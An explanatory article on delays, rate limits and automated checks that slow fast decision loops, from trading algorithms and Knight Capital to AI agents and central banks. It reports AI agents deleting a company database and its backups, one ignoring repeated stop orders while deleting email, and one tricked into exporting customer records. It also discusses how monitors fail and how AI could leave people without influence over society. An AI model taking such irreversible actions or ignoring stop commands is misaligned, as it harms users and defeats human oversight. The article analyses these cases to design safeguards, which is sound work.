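# Deliberate delays and speed limits on automated decisions

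## Background: fast automated loops and the ways to slow them

Deliberate delays make an automated system wait before it acts, and speed limits cap how often it may act. Exchanges and payment systems have long used both. An exchange may hold each incoming order for a fraction of a millisecond, and a bank may hold an unusual transfer until the next day. The same measures now matter for AI agents, which are language models that plan and take actions over several steps using connected tools.

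### Decision loops and the speed gap

A decision loop is a system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts, and whose actions change what it observes next. Two booksellers on Amazon built one by accident. In the spring of 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found them asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. He watched the prices for a week and worked out the sellers' pricing rules, which Adweek reprinted. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

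Each rule is harmless alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 every day, which would take a $100 price above $23 million in under eight weeks. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath finally noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

A trading program goes through the same cycle. It reads the latest prices, decides what to offer and sends orders, and those orders move the prices that it and every rival program read next. But its latency, the time between an event and the system's response, is much shorter. The booksellers' programs took hours to respond. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, pointed out that trading algorithms respond within microseconds (millionths of a second) and that exchanges execute hundreds of orders within a millisecond.

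Low latency is dangerous only when a loop can do serious harm before the people responsible for it can stop it. The speed gap is the difference between the time the loop needs to do that harm and the time those people need to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single request to the cloud provider deleted everything. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. If the staff would have needed five minutes to notice the problem and cut off the agent's access, the speed gap was four minutes and 51 seconds.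 Because one request did the damage, a stop button would not have helped once the agent had sent it.

### Wiener's warning

The worry is older than electronic markets. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a *Science* paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people can in principle understand any machine they build. But they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless, just as working brakes don't help a driver who sees the wall too late.

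The power to switch a machine off is therefore not enough, because somebody also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position. His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by a computer's standards, but the owner's information still arrives after the harm.

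Wiener concluded from this that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene before it is complete, its makers had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Deliberate delays make the action slower or keep it revocable for longer, so that people may still be able to correct a mistake about the purpose.

Wiener also observed that the difficulty arises whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. Institutions are slower than individuals, so they face a wider gap. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that legal answers arrive slowly, and only after an AI agent has caused harm.

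Wiener based his argument on fables and a program that played checkers. Measurements came half a century later, mostly from stock markets, and understanding them requires some vocabulary.

### One trade in one stock

Suppose a share is worth about $10.01. A market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and to sell 100 at $10.02. The American stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes market makers similarly in its page *Market Maker*. The two-cent gap between these prices is the spread. If an investor who wants shares at once buys 100 at $10.02, and another who wants cash sells 100 at $10.00, the market maker earns $2 for being available to both. A narrower spread would make trading cheaper for the investors.

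Now a stock-index contract jumps in Chicago, and the share is suddenly worth $10.06. The market maker's offer to sell at $10.02 is out of date. Its program sends a message to withdraw the offer, while other programs that saw the same jump send orders to buy at $10.02. Modern stock exchanges mostly use continuous trading, which means they match orders one at a time in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message arrives first, the market maker sells 100 shares worth $10.06 each for $10.02 each and loses $4. Traders use the term "sniping" for trading against an outdated price before the person who posted it can withdraw it.

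If ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, join the race, the market maker loses nine times out of ten. An ordinary sale at $10.02 earns it one cent a share over the true value, so each sniping wipes out the profit on four ordinary trades of the same size. It has to recover the money by widening the spread, which every investor then pays. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of the market for this. Even if all firms learn the news at the same instant and own identical equipment, an exchange that handles messages one at a time must put one firm first, and that firm gains. Firms therefore keep spending money to be slightly faster than one another.

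For years nobody could say how much money was at stake in these races, because ordinary market data leave out the failed orders needed to identify them. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large stocks over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including the failed attempts. In the 100 largest stocks, it found about 537 races per stock per day, roughly one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume, and the paper estimated that a market design without sniping would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. These figures come from one exchange over a short period and depend on what counts as a race. Allowing a race to last up to three milliseconds doubled the share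 of volume to 44%.

### The family of measures

People have tried to slow such loops in five main ways. The lengths below are typical ones, and exceptions exist in every row.

| Measure | How it works | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Order delay | An exchange adds a wait to incoming orders | Hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds |
| Batching | The system collects orders over an interval and handles them together | A tenth of a second to several seconds |
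| Pause on alarm | The system halts or slows when a measured quantity crosses a threshold | Seconds to minutes, occasionally the rest of the day |
| Rate limit | A cap restricts the number or value of actions in a period | Caps per second, minute or day; actions below the cap do not wait |
| Holding period | A set time passes between a decision and its effect, and someone can cancel meanwhile | Hours to days |

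Traders call an order delay a speed bump. A symmetric speed bump applies to all orders, while an asymmetric one exempts some, such as market makers' withdrawals, which then take effect before the snipers' orders. Budish and colleagues proposed a form of batching called the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price. A circuit breaker, named after the household switch, is a pause triggered by an alarm.

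Some ways to slow automated loops already appear in guidance for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers let operators respond in stages, starting with throttling (a rate limit) and pausing, then isolating the agent, and finally terminating it. It places these controls outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent cannot tamper with them. It also calls for whoever controls the agent's working environment to reverse the agent's effects where necessary, since halting an agent does not restore what it has deleted.

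### Removing a speed advantage and buying reaction time

A one-day hold is about 250 million times as long as the 350-microsecond delay that the American exchange IEX adds to orders, and the two do different jobs. The time a person needs to react falls between them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites two figures from earlier research: a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities the fastest that anyone can notice a signal and physically respond is about one second. That second is nearly 3,000 times as long as IEX's delay. Even the tenth of a second in a frequent batch auction is too short for anybody at a screen to stop a bad order.

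Such delays can remove the reward for being fastest. In a batch auction with an interval of a tenth of a second, arriving five microseconds ahead of a rival usually earns nothing, and the market maker's program nearly always has time to withdraw an outdated price. The interval acts as a latency floor, a minimum time within which being faster brings no advantage, and it works without anyone monitoring it.

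In 2016, the SEC was deciding how long a delay an exchange could impose and still keep legal protection for its prices. FIA PTG, an association of trading firms, objected that one millisecond is very short for people but "excessively long" for computers. The SEC asked whether a delay was short enough to leave investors fair and efficient access to an exchange's prices, and SEC staff guidance accepted anything under one millisecond. A delay that short gives a person no time to step in and stop a faulty program, which is a separate matter from fair access.

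Other delays, such as waiting periods before a purchase, are meant to give people or institutions time to react. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes such pauses as a way of making people reflect before they commit themselves, though it offers a framework with examples and does not measure how often people change their minds. A delay gives people time to react only if it lasts longer than their response takes, the right person learns in time that something is wrong (Wiener's point about ataxia), and that person can still cancel the action. The two booksellers had most of a day between price changes, for weeks, but the long gaps did not help because neither of them looked. An hour's hold on the deletion at PocketOS would easily have been long enough for staff to respond, but without an alert to them it would only have postponed the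 loss.

Markets also produce price swings that end before anyone can respond. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 cases in American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, changing by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied a nearly identical definition to 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on one day of frenzied trading, so the totals overstate the general rise.

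The two teams also disagree about the cause. Johnson and colleagues attribute the events to simple, fast algorithms crowding into the same strategies. Henrichs and colleagues think that many of them begin when traders cancel orders and leave too few offers in the market, which human traders can do as well. If they are right, slowing the fastest firms might not prevent many of these jumps. An automatic pause can still help after a jump has begun, because software can trigger it within milliseconds and then stop trading long enough for people to look. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which unfolded over minutes, gave regulators a strong reason to want such pauses.

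So evidence that a delay serves one purpose is not automatically evidence that it serves the other. The London estimate of a 17% saving supports the claim that removing a speed advantage makes trading cheaper. It is not evidence about whether a delay would stop a runaway program, because the saving doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Nor would a batch interval have helped PocketOS, because the deletion of its database didn't involve competitors trying to act first. Likewise, a bank's success in catching fraud by holding transfers overnight is not evidence about how delays affect spreads.

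A latency floor could plausibly connect the two, because it lets a firm run a slower automated safety check on its orders without losing its place to a rival. This argument applies only to software checks, though, and it would need evidence that firms use the extra time for them. Tiny delays can also have unintended effects. Johnson found that, in half a second of trading in Suncor stock, late price reports arrived in bunches a few milliseconds before sudden price changes. Algorithms may have caused the changes by mistaking the bunches for a burst of activity. One episode proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that a delay too short for people to notice is harmless.

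Delays long enough for people to react usually have greater drawbacks than a 350-microsecond delay, which a trader barely notices. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions, and that even effective human oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works without supervision. A company that holds every action of its agent for a day loses most of the agent's value, so it has to choose which actions are worth delaying.

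## Find out whether a loop outruns the people responsible for it

Before a company slows a system down, it should check whether there is a speed gap at all. That takes four estimates, the last of which is the time until the harm is serious or irreversible:

speed gap = (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) − time to serious harm

If the result is above zero, the harm comes first.

Suppose a purchasing agent can spend $2,000 a minute, and its owner would call a loss of $20,000 serious. The agent can do serious harm in ten minutes. An alert takes two minutes to reach the engineer on call, who needs 15 minutes to get to a laptop and decide what to do, and one more to cut off the agent's access. The response takes 18 minutes, so the speed gap is eight minutes and the owner loses $36,000.

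These estimates tend to be too optimistic. Detection ends when somebody who can act knows about the problem, so an alert in an unread inbox doesn't count. Deciding includes finding whoever has the authority to stop a system that earns money. Acting ends when the last harmful action stops, which may be well after someone presses the stop button. A careful estimate is made for a bad hour, such as a Sunday night, and is based on a drill where possible. If a single request does all the damage, as at PocketOS, the gap is almost as long as the whole response.

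### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software ran out of control. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in enough detail to work out how much time people had to intervene.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the setting that turned on Power Peg, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server switched on Power Peg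 and kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

The program turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million for every minute the program ran, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

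By either of two measures, Knight had less than a minute before the harm was serious. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, and at its average pace the program passed that limit in about one second. A looser measure is the $7.5 million Knight lost in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data. At $10 million a minute, the program took about 44 seconds to lose that much.

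Knight could have started to detect the problem about an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in the account. But their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new shares came from.

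Knight's technicians therefore spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the program went on trading. The firm had no procedure for such an incident. At one point the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

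If Knight had told its staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards, they might have needed three minutes, one each to notice, decide and act. At the average rate of loss, that would have cost about $31 million instead of $460 million. That response would still have been too slow to keep the loss under $7.5 million. To do that, Knight needed software that stopped the orders automatically at a preset limit, or somebody to read the e-mails before the market opened.

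Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Speed made the original mistake expensive but had little to do with causing it, and a second technician could have caught it by checking the installation.

### What 695 agent incidents show about the window to intervene

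Few failures of AI agents are documented in this much detail, but there are many shorter accounts. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 public incidents by how the interaction between people and the agent broke down. They started with the 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the linked news reports and discarded 255 because the system was not an agent, had caused no failure or harm, or had caused harm that did not arise in its dealings with people.

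Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include many chatbots. They classify 453 of the incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent took the lead.

In 60 incidents (9%), people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. The agent had taken the lead in 54 of these, more than a fifth of all high-autonomy incidents. In 42 incidents (6%), somebody tried to stop the agent, overrule it or bring in a human, and failed. Of these, 17 were high-autonomy and 25 were low-autonomy, mostly cases where the system carried on or got worse after the user objected. The 42 include failed handovers to a human, so they are only a rough count of agents that ignored an objection.

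The cases show that different parts of the response can be too slow. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to delete her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she got to her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 e-mails. She knew what to do but had no quick way to do it. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone tricked it with a request that looked like routine administration. The firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left, so faster decisions would not have helped. Knight's staff saw the symptom early but lost time deciding what to do. A stop button that worked from a phone would have helped the director at Meta, but not the financial firm or Knight.

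The collection cannot show how often agents outrun people, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. Journalists prefer dramatic failures, and companies that catch an agent in time rarely publicize it, so the collection mostly lacks cases where the window was long enough. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in all. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products.

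A more basic obstacle to using such records for a time budget is that neither database shows how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether anyone had to approve them, or whether anyone could undo them. A company can still use the incidents as a list of things that go wrong and estimate its own response to each.

### When a delay would not help

Slowing a system that has a positive speed gap may not solve the problem. One way to check is to imagine the same system running at a hundredth of its speed, with the same staff and screens. At that pace, Knight's program would have lost about $4.6 million in the 45 minutes its staff needed to stop it, so its speed made the error so costly.

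The kind of delay matters too. Delaying each of Knight's orders by one second would not have changed how many the program sent per minute. Only a cap on the number of orders, or a delay long enough for someone to cancel them, would have reduced the damage.

Sometimes the problem is volume. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking everything takes 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. If the company has two reviewers and holds every action for a day, most actions still go out unchecked after the delay. Capping the agent's actions at the number two people can check would fix this, but the company would lose most of the agent's work.

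In other cases people have plenty of time but cannot see that anything is wrong. An agent from Lovable, whose tool builds applications, wrote an access check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users. Running the agent more slowly would not have made the mistake easier to see. Wang and colleagues counted 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people, against the 60 in which people saw the failure too late to stop it. Where the agent had taken the lead, though, a late or missing chance to intervene was more common than an unnoticed error, by 54 to 38. Publicity affects both counts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that speed matters more as agents do more on their own.

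Finally, people may see the harm and have time to stop it but depend too heavily on the system to turn it off. A hospital that can no longer schedule its operations without an AI system will probably keep using a faulty one, however much time it has to decide. Organizations that depend on a system this way need a fallback, such as staff who can still do the work themselves.

### Price jumps faster than human reaction

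The best-known claim that speed has put a system beyond human control is about the stock market. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued that faster trading produces a new kind of behaviour as people lose the ability to intervene. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, they found that price jumps became more common as their duration fell below human response times. In their 2012 version, Johnson and colleagues associated the new behaviour with crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds.

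Such jumps are too short for anyone to intervene, but that doesn't show that algorithms cause them by reacting to one another. Much of the later work points to other causes.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, examined 5,529 jumps in the shares of large American companies in 2007 and 2008. They reasoned that if fast algorithms were reacting to each other's trades, the price should move in many small steps. But in nearly 60% of the jumps, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In more than 40%, a single order moved it by the full 0.8% that defines a jump, and a human could have placed that order. Jumps were also much rarer in shares with plenty of offers at every price. Apple had nine in 2008, while Goldman Sachs, whose list of offers had many gaps, had 124.

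Braun and colleagues' data recorded times only to the second, a real weakness in a study of events this short. Henrichs and colleagues later used much finer timestamps and found that the spread was widening before the jumps began, and that the largest price moves tended to follow very little trading. Both findings fit their explanation, a brief shortage of offers, better than they fit a chain reaction.

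Other researchers blame the rules or different traders. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) traces the jumps to the splitting of American trading among many exchanges. The rules there protect only the best price on each exchange, and traders aggressively use a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, studied large British shares in 2014 and 2015 and found that firms trading mainly for clients appeared to drive the extreme moves. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders start extreme price shocks, but found that these traders worsen the shocks by trading in the same direction. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers identify a shock. On balance, fast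 trading looks more like an amplifier of these jumps than their usual cause.

A price jump that nobody can stop may do little harm. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* puts the number of such jumps at about a dozen a day in the American stock market and notes that many traders no longer keep track of them. In the data from 2007 and 2008, the average jump was about 1.5%, and fewer than one in 50 exceeded 5%. A quarter of the jumps almost completely reversed after a single trade, although about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move even many trades later. Someone who sold at the bottom usually lost only a little money. The time budget is how long a loop needs to do serious harm, and for most of these jumps that is much longer than the second or so that the jump lasts.

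### Institutions that fall behind

The same worry exists about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People exert that influence partly by voting and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also serve people because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want, and those that hold back from replacing people lose out to rivals that don't.

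Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind competitors whose AI systems decide faster. Regulators may adapt more slowly than the technology spreads, and financial markets may move too quickly for people to take part at all. The paper's clearest example of the problem of speed is culture. Societies have slowly learned to cope with spam, online propaganda and addictive feeds, but AI could produce new harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. The paper treats this acceleration as a danger in itself, even if ideas still have to appeal to people to spread.

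Slowing all this down a hundredfold would solve some of the problem. For instance, people would have time to get used to each new kind of propaganda. But a government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has little reason to listen to its citizens, and making the companies' software wait a day wouldn't change that. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex" for people to oversee, and a delay by itself addresses only the speed. Their central concern is that society will stop relying on human work, which would be a problem even if it happened slowly.

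The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict to begin early, because people react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it may well fail, since companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing the law and public opinion.

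The disagreement is partly about whether society can respond in time. Protest, elections and new laws are how a society detects a problem, decides what to do and acts, and they help only if they work before the change becomes irreversible. Neither paper estimates how long that response would take or how soon the change would become irreversible. Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, and if people act on their expectations, they may detect the problem well before the harm begins. But one of his historical examples, the development from muzzle-loading guns to nuclear weapons, took about a century, so it is weak evidence about whether institutions could keep up with a change that takes ten years.

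Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more such a rule costs, they argue, the more people gain by evading it. They also suggest faster democratic processes, and AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the pace of other AI systems. Both would narrow the speed gap by speeding up the response instead of slowing the loop.

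## Decide whether to slow the machine or speed up the check

A delay gives people more time before a loop does serious harm. The other way to close the speed gap is to make the check as fast as the loop, for example with the automatic limit that Knight Capital lacked. A computer can compare an order with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second, so the check would hardly have slowed the firm's ordinary orders.

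Fast checks come in three main forms. Before each action takes effect, software can enforce rules that people wrote in advance. An automated monitor can watch for trouble and either alert someone or block the action. A central bank can commit beforehand to lend or buy automatically in an emergency, so nobody has to wait for a committee.

### The Bank of England's doubts about human approval

The usual safeguard for an AI agent is a human in the loop who approves what it does. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on human approval for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". She expects finance to become faster and more autonomous, and pointed out that nobody wrote the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind.

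This is mostly a forecast. Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research. In an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

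The Bank and the FCA also run an AI Consortium, whose members come mainly from banks, technology companies and universities. In February its members discussed how agents might speed up decisions so much that escalation procedures, kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Some asked whether this was a new problem, since trading algorithms are already fast. Others replied that AI is less predictable. At the June meeting, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, though it may not be practical everywhere. These are the members' own views, not Bank policy, and many of their employers would save money if fewer actions needed approval.

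Breeden said the Bank is instead studying whether developers could build public policy goals into trading agents' objectives, and whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI caused a meltdown. The Bank is also working on *Project Logos*, a study led by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS wants to compare them with simpler rule-based traders, find out what makes them all move the same way, and test interventions. The project is still running, so regulators can't yet use it to judge which of these ideas work.

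### Rules that software enforces before each action

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, describes a pre-execution check performed by software called a legal interlock. The person responsible for an agent first sets out, in a legal document written in ordinary language, what the agent may do. If a provision, such as a spending limit, is precise enough, a coded rule accompanies the text.

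Whenever the agent tries to do something with legal consequences, the interlock confirms that this is the agent registered under that identity. It then compares the proposed action with the owner's rules and with any rules the owner has agreed with the other party. There are four possible results:

- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Deny:** the interlock blocks it.
- **Escalate:** a named person decides, because the rules don't settle the matter or because they require a human decision.
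- **Forward:** the interlock passes the question to a central system that holds the agent's current permissions.

Suppose a client asks Bank A to send $80,000 abroad, and Bank A's payments agent may send up to $50,000 without a further check. The interlock checks the payment against the agent's limit, the client's instruction and the contract between the two banks. Because the amount is over the limit, the interlock queries the central system before releasing any money. Bank B's agent has its own interlock running the same version of the shared rules. If the client changes its mind before the payment goes out, the central system withdraws the agent's authority to pay.

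Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance" and present it as an answer to Wiener's problem of machines that act too fast for anyone to correct. They compare the agent's owner to an investor who sets buy and sell prices and is responsible for the resulting trades. One person can govern far more actions this way than by approving each one, but the results depend on how well that person foresaw what the agent would do.

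Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works, and the paper lists testing it as an open question. Its best evidence comes from Australian experiments with a similar layer of software around language models that gave advice on behalf of governments. In one experiment, the layer improved the answers of all four leading models tested, over about 12,600 responses. In another, a small model inside the layer was better at refusing the right requests than any of the leading models without it. These results support putting the rules outside the model, but the experiments covered only single answers to questions, and the researchers explicitly excluded agents from their recommendations.

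### Monitors that alert or block

A rule works only for harm somebody has described, but monitors can look for anything unusual, such as an agent that suddenly opens new outside connections or starts copying itself. Blycha and colleagues would then restrict what the agent may do, before it has broken any rule.

A monitor that blocks actions takes over detecting, deciding and acting, while one that only sends alerts speeds up detection but leaves people to decide and act. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its permitted environment. In one simulated market, a fast rule outside the model stopped crashes.

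But a monitor that can block actions will sometimes block the wrong ones. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand, people have to sort out 1,000 mistakes every day. A wrong refusal can also put a company in breach of contract, so Blycha and colleagues would limit how far a monitor can restrict an agent. They would let the monitor deny actions or ask for human approval, but never permit something the written rules forbid. A mistaken monitor could then let harm through only where the rules already had a gap.

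One of the consortium's working groups suggested that firms prepare their responses as well. Its four steps are to identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand. These steps are sensible preparation, but during a fast failure firms should contain the problem before diagnosing it, as Knight should have done.

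### Emergency money promised in advance

Central banks face a larger version of the same problem. In a panic they lend to banks or buy assets, but officials usually decide how to do this as the crisis develops. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours. The damage might be done by the time officials had met.

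Danielsson and Uthemann propose facilities that start automatically when conditions reach a preset trigger. In a later policy brief (2025), they also recommend direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of private firms.

As well as saving time, an automatic facility may prevent the panic if its promise is credible. Suppose a bond is worth $100 if investors stay calm but would fall to $70 if they all rushed to sell. An investor who expects a rush is better off selling now at $95, and if enough investors think this way, they cause the fall they feared. If the central bank has committed to buy at $96, nobody has a reason to accept $95 out of fear, so the rush need not start and the central bank may never have to buy a bond.

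A simple trigger goes off whether the price fell because of panic or bad news. If the bond is really worth only $80, the central bank loses $16 on each one it buys. Investors may also take bigger risks if they know that somebody will rescue them. The type of automatic response matters too. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may anticipate halts that follow a fixed rule. An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell before it does, while a promise to buy gives that investor a reason to wait.

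Their argument rests on a theoretical model of how investors respond to one another. The model shows how AI could make crises faster, but doesn't measure how much faster they have become. Business Quarter reports a similar worry from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which thinks widespread autonomous systems could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond. The committee also thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is limited so far.

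### Where fast checks fail

Rules don't cover what their writers did not foresee. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online business under two rules, a spending ceiling and a list of approved trading partners. It could mislead customers about prices without breaking either rule. They propose having a second AI system judge whether a price is misleading, but that check is no longer a simple rule and can itself make mistakes.

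Adding more monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three monitors, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets through. If all three miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single monitor.

There are good reasons to expect shared mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson expects most public and private institutions to end up running the same few models. Blycha and colleagues cite research which found that language models recognize their own answers and rate them more highly than those of other models, so they suggest running the monitor on a different model from the agent. That should help, but perhaps not enough. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), members warned that similar models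 could produce the same errors even when they come from different suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann add that AI is least reliable in an unprecedented crisis, when a central bank would most need it.

A firm's own monitors can also miss errors that spread slowly across many firms. The consortium noted that these errors may become visible only when someone compares firms. Speeding up the monitor inside each firm would not fix this problem.

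Courts and regulators can't speed up in the same way either. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one in July. Filing the case alone took four months. Some of this delay is waste that good records of what an agent did would reduce. But courts also need time to gather evidence and hear both sides, and a judgment made without doing so would be worth much less.

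Governments have been trying to turn laws into code since at least 2018. Blycha and colleagues report that most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on precise rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit or how much tax someone owes. Broader standards, such as whether a company acted reasonably, are much harder to code. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for an AI kill switch without waiting for regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

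### Three questions for choosing

If someone can specify the harmful case in advance, a rule enforced by software is usually better than a delay, because it stops the harmful actions without holding up the others. It is easy to specify a spending limit, but hard to specify what counts as misleading a customer.

A delay is worth much more when a mistake would be permanent, because it gives people and institutions that work more slowly a chance to find what the fast check missed. When a mistake is easy to reverse, the company can let the action through and review it later.

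**Does delay itself do harm?** Waiting an hour before deleting old files does almost no harm, but waiting an hour for emergency lending could ruin a bank. Stopping a system can be worse than slowing it. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points out that other systems may depend on the AI, so shutting it down could cause more disruption than leaving it on. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that also blocks payments across the financial system.

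| Action | Specify the harm in advance? | Undo it? | Does delay do harm? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trade that breaks a firm's position limit | Yes | Only at a cost | Yes, prices move | Block it automatically |
| Deleting a database and its backups | Partly, since some deletions are legitimate | No | Rarely | Hold it and alert someone |
| Changing a price in an online shop | Partly | Usually | A little | Let it through and review it later |
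| Emergency lending to a sound bank | Mostly | Mostly, if the bank repays | Yes, severely | Commit to it in advance |

The answer is often to do both. For example, a company can have software reject the deletions it can identify as wrong and hold the rest for an hour.

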